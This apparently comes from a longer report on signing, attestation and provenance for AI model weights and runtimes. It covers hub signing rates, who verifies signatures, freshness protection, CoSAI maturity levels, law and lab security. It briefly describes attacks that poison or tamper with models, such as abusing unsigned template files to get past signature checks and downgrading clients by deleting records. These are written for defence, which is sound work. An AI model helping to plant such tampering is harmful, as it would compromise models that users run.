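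Publishers commonly sign the weights or the container but not templates and other small files, which people expect to edit, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). The paper's attack uses the unsigned files, so it gets past the signature check. It fails if the publisher signs everything and the client verifies everything when it runs the model. The paper describes complete signing as rare on open hubs but gives no count.

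### Counting the signatures

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models for 2026. The nearest figure is from a 2023 study, in which 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%) had signed commits. A commit is a saved version of a repository and is linked to a digest of every file in that version, so signing one is roughly equivalent to signing a manifest. The figure predates OMS, so it is weak evidence of how common signing is on Hugging Face today.

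A new count could start with repositories that contain a model.sig file, the default name in OMS. Researchers would then need to verify each signature, check that it covers all the files and confirm that the expected publisher made it. They should also weight the result by downloads. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) reported that 97,940 of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, or 3.3%, had more than 100 downloads. If a few dozen popular publishers began signing, they could protect a large share of users but barely change the percentage of signed models.

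A high signing rate can also be misleading. A 2024 comparison of four registries, including Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increases their number and good tools improve their quality. A hub that required signing without providing good tools could have many signatures that clients can't use, for example because they can't find the right public key.

Automatic signing can inflate measures of how many developers sign their work. *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github* (Shittu, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) examined 16.1 million commits by 71,694 developers. GitHub had made most of the signatures itself, because it automatically signs changes that people make through its website. Fewer than 6% of the developers had ever signed a commit with their own key. Nearly half of that group later stopped signing while they were still active, and older accounts were more likely to have stopped.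 Almost nobody revoked expired keys.

The sample includes hobby projects, so professional teams may do better. But the results suggest that hubs shouldn't expect millions of publishers to manage their own keys.

Shittu and colleagues point out that someone who takes over a GitHub account can make a malicious change on GitHub's website that gets a "verified" badge. Kaggle's method has the same weakness, since Kaggle signs for whoever is logged in. A hub can get nearly every model signed this way, but the signatures won't protect clients from a stolen publisher login. Hubs could offer automatic signing to everyone, display signatures that publishers make under an outside identity, and label the two kinds differently.

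### Who checks the signatures

Kaggle verifies signatures on its own servers and shows users the result. Users can also check signatures themselves, either by running a small program (a notebook) that Kaggle hosts or by downloading the model and running the verification tool on their own machine. Only the check on the user's machine is independent of Kaggle, because an intruder who controlled Kaggle could change the notebook's result along with the model.

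To verify a model's signature, NVIDIA asks users to install a tool, download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run a command. Many people will probably skip this, and NIM, NVIDIA's packaged runtime, doesn't do it for them. Because the certificate comes from NGC's own servers, a company should save one copy, as with NVIDIA's certificate for skills.

Checks inside the loading software would reach far more people. In July 2026 Maruseac still described them as future work for PyTorch and JAX. He also named Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own computers. Ollama can download a model in the background the first time a script runs, so the user may never handle the files or think to check them.

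Verification is much more common for the software underneath a runtime. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines and sign them, and the package manager checks the signature when it installs one. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts this with programming-language registries, which accept files from anyone with an account. RubyGems, the Ruby registry, has an older signing system that few people use, and its installer checks those signatures only if the user asks.

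OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) describes a new security tab on PyPI package pages that makes attestations easier to find. The tab helps developers who are choosing a library, but automated installs don't use it, so the installer has to check the attestation and stop if it's missing or wrong.

### Who publishes provenance

Signing and attestation are much more widely used on package registries than on model hubs because some registries create attestations by default. These attestations build on trusted publishing, in which an automated job proves its identity to the registry and gets a short-lived credential instead of using a stored password. The registry can then identify which job uploaded the file.

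Nesbitt explains that npm, the JavaScript registry, has generated provenance by default since July 2025 for packages published through trusted publishing from a supported build service. The provenance names the source repository, the commit and the build process. PyPI's usual attestation records less. For example, the attestation for pip 26.2.2, Python's package installer, identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded the file but isn't full build provenance. A company that wants to know exactly how a Python package in its runtime was built may therefore need more than PyPI provides.

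A December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a company that makes computer-vision software, shows how attestations can help even when they don't prevent an attack. The attackers first published malicious versions with valid attestations through the project's own release process. They then used a leaked upload token to publish a second batch, which had no attestations. A client that required attestations would have rejected only the second batch, but investigators could use the difference to work out how the attackers had published each version.

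Hugging Face introduced its own form of trusted publishing in June 2026. Its *Changelog* says that jobs on GitHub, GitLab and other build systems can now upload models without a stored token, and compares this with npm and PyPI. The entry doesn't mention attestations, but adding them would be a sensible next step because the hub now receives the kind of verified identity that those two registries use to make them. For a large model trained on a private cluster, such an attestation would cover only the upload job, not the months of training before it.

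Most models on the hub come with little information about their origins. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1,922,385 models and found that 7.1% named a training dataset and 29.6% named a base model. The second figure understates disclosure, since a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. These labels are unsigned claims, and anyone who can edit the repository can change them.

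Erfan and colleagues generated a bill of materials for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. These averaged 54.31 out of 100 for completeness. The basic structure was always complete, but information about limitations, safety risks and environmental impact was often missing. The researchers generated the bills with an automatic tool, so the study doesn't show that model publishers issue them. The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, so an entry naming the wrong dataset would score higher than a blank one.

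The gap between software packages and models is widest for repeatable builds. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of the packages in one recent version of Debian produce identical bytes when Debian's test system rebuilds them. None of the 198 quantized model repositories they examined recorded the build environment. The two figures are not fully comparable, because some quantized files can be rebuilt by guessing the missing settings. Debian also took about a decade to reach its current rate.

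Large labs may keep detailed records of their training runs, but outsiders can rarely see them. Maruseac hopes that within a few years every dataset and model will have signed provenance, which an existing tool called GUAC could turn into a searchable map. If a dataset turned out to be bad, a company could then find every model trained on it, although GUAC can trace only the links that someone has recorded.

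### Who protects freshness

Almost no model distributors protect clients from being served an outdated signed release. No hub appears to use TUF or anything similar, and an OMS signature has no date after which clients should look for a newer release. NVIDIA's catalogue shows the "Signed" badge on old versions in a model's version history, so the badge doesn't mean that NVIDIA still recommends that version.

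Runtimes are somewhat better protected. Debian's signed package list can include an expiry date, after which Debian's package manager rejects the list. This protects the operating system and any drivers or libraries that come with it, but not a copy of vLLM that an engineer installs from elsewhere.

The best examples for models are still Google's Chrome and Meta's private servers for WhatsApp, where one company controls both ends of the connection.

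### What guidance, law and lab policies require

CoSAI divides model signing into three maturity levels:

- **Level 1, basic artifact integrity.** A signature ties the model's files to the identity of whoever made them.
- **Level 2, signature chaining and lineage.** Signed records also connect the model to what it came from, such as a base model or a dataset.
- **Level 3, structured attestations and policy.** The records describe how the producer made and tested the model, and the client's systems enforce rules about them automatically.

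NVIDIA's catalogue meets the first level. The levels are a useful order for adopting signatures, but none requires freshness, so a company at level 3 could still be open to rollback and freeze attacks. It should treat protection against these attacks as a separate requirement, and can start on it before reaching level 3.

CoSAI also expects companies at different levels to work together, and recommends that strict systems "gracefully degrade" when a supplier offers only basic signatures. But if a client accepts a basic signature whenever the fuller records are missing, a malicious distributor could delete those records to get the weaker check. The client should instead store the level it expects from each supplier and reject anything lower until someone approves the change.

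Government guidance recommends integrity checks but mostly leaves the details open. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and agencies in four other countries, advises organisations to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each artifact came from and that nobody has altered it. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to publish digests of the model components they share, though an unsigned digest gives little protection against an attacker who has compromised the hub.

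The European Union's AI Act is binding but more general. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. Article 15 will require systems in high-risk uses to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, including by poisoning a model. Neither article names a signature format or limits how long a client may run an old release. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will add duties for many commercial software products, including a secure way of distributing updates, which should matter more for runtimes than for weights.

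The large labs' public security commitments have focused on theft. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its models in May 2025, one of the main measures was a limit on outgoing network traffic, which makes it harder to copy weights out of the company. The limit does not stop an insider from replacing a file. Anthropic also required two people to authorise access to weights, which helps against both theft and tampering. Labs could also commit to signing weights at the end of training and verifying them before every load. An outside auditor could test compliance without seeing the weights.

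### Is slow adoption reasonable?

There is a fair case for waiting to adopt signing and attestation. Attackers uploaded most known malicious models from their own accounts and could have signed them. No rollback or freeze attack on weights is publicly known. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models after an intruder got into its internal systems in July 2026.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, describes developers who ask what a signature would add when they already have an encrypted connection, a digest from the registry and a file that pins it. He concedes that on an ordinary day it adds little visible beyond some extra computing and configuration.

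Signing systems can also fail. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the security company Chainguard, describes a flaw the company disclosed in Sigstore that let a thief turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access. Certificates that last only minutes are supposed to prevent this. A strict check can also take a service down if someone signs a release incorrectly. And if no client verifies a publisher's signatures, the work of signing benefits nobody.

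But the lack of known attacks is weak evidence when few clients would notice one. Nesbitt replies to the sceptical developers that a pinned digest shows only that the bytes haven't changed since the developer pinned them, not that they were the right bytes to begin with.

Publishers also have to sign before an attack for the signature to be much use afterwards. A publisher that starts signing after a break-in first has to find a copy it still trusts. After the break-in at Hugging Face, users without a publisher's signature to check had to wait while the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what the intruder had done.

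Whether verification is worthwhile depends on what the client has to lose. Suppose it costs a company $20,000 a year in staff time and computing, and a tampered model would cost the company $5 million. Verification pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an incident by 0.4 percentage points (20,000 ÷ 5,000,000). A hobbyist who would spend $50 worth of time to avoid a $500 loss needs a reduction of 10 percentage points. It's therefore reasonable for hobbyists to wait until their software checks signatures automatically, but much less so for a company whose model handles customers' data or can use tools.

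A student who publishes a small experiment can wait for the hub to automate signing, but a lab whose model has millions of downloads should sign now, because signing costs very little compared with training. CoSAI oversells signing when it tells producers that it makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature proves what a publisher released, so if the release was faulty, the signature could help the person making the claim.

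Publishers have little reason to sign models until clients check signatures, which clients can't do while models are unsigned. A few organisations could break this deadlock. Hugging Face could sign uploads by default, and loaders such as Ollama could check the signatures. Refusing every unsigned model would block nearly everything on the hub, so a loader could begin by refusing unsigned files only from publishers that normally sign. An attacker then couldn't bypass the check on those publishers' files by deleting the signature.

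### Tools, attacks and current use

The second column assumes that clients make the check and stop if it fails.

| Tool | What it stops | State of use for models and runtimes |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a digest | Silent replacement of a file the client has already approved | Rare in public code that loads models |
| One signed manifest (OMS) | Arbitrary installation, lookalike publishers, and changes to any file it covers | NVIDIA's catalogue and IBM's Granite models; at least a prototype at Kaggle |
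| Keyless signing with a monitored log | Does not stop a stolen login, but can reveal its use | Common for software packages; Maruseac's recommended method for models |
| Several required signatures and an offline root | Theft of a single key | Sigstore's own root; no model publisher known |
| TUF | Rollback, freeze, fast-forward and endless data attacks, and mixing files from different dates | Sigstore's list of trusted services; no model hub known |
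| Signed release statement | Untested combinations of weights, adapter, template and runtime | A similar design exists for cars; no public use for models known |
| Build provenance | Files that someone uploads outside the official build process | Default for many npm packages; rare for models |
| Independent rebuilding | A backdoor added during a build or quantization | Routine testing at Debian; experiments with quantized models |
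| Delay before updating | Malicious updates that others find within days | Available in common update tools; little is known about its use for models |
| Remote attestation | A server that runs software the client hasn't approved | Meta, Apple and some cloud services; most API customers receive no report |
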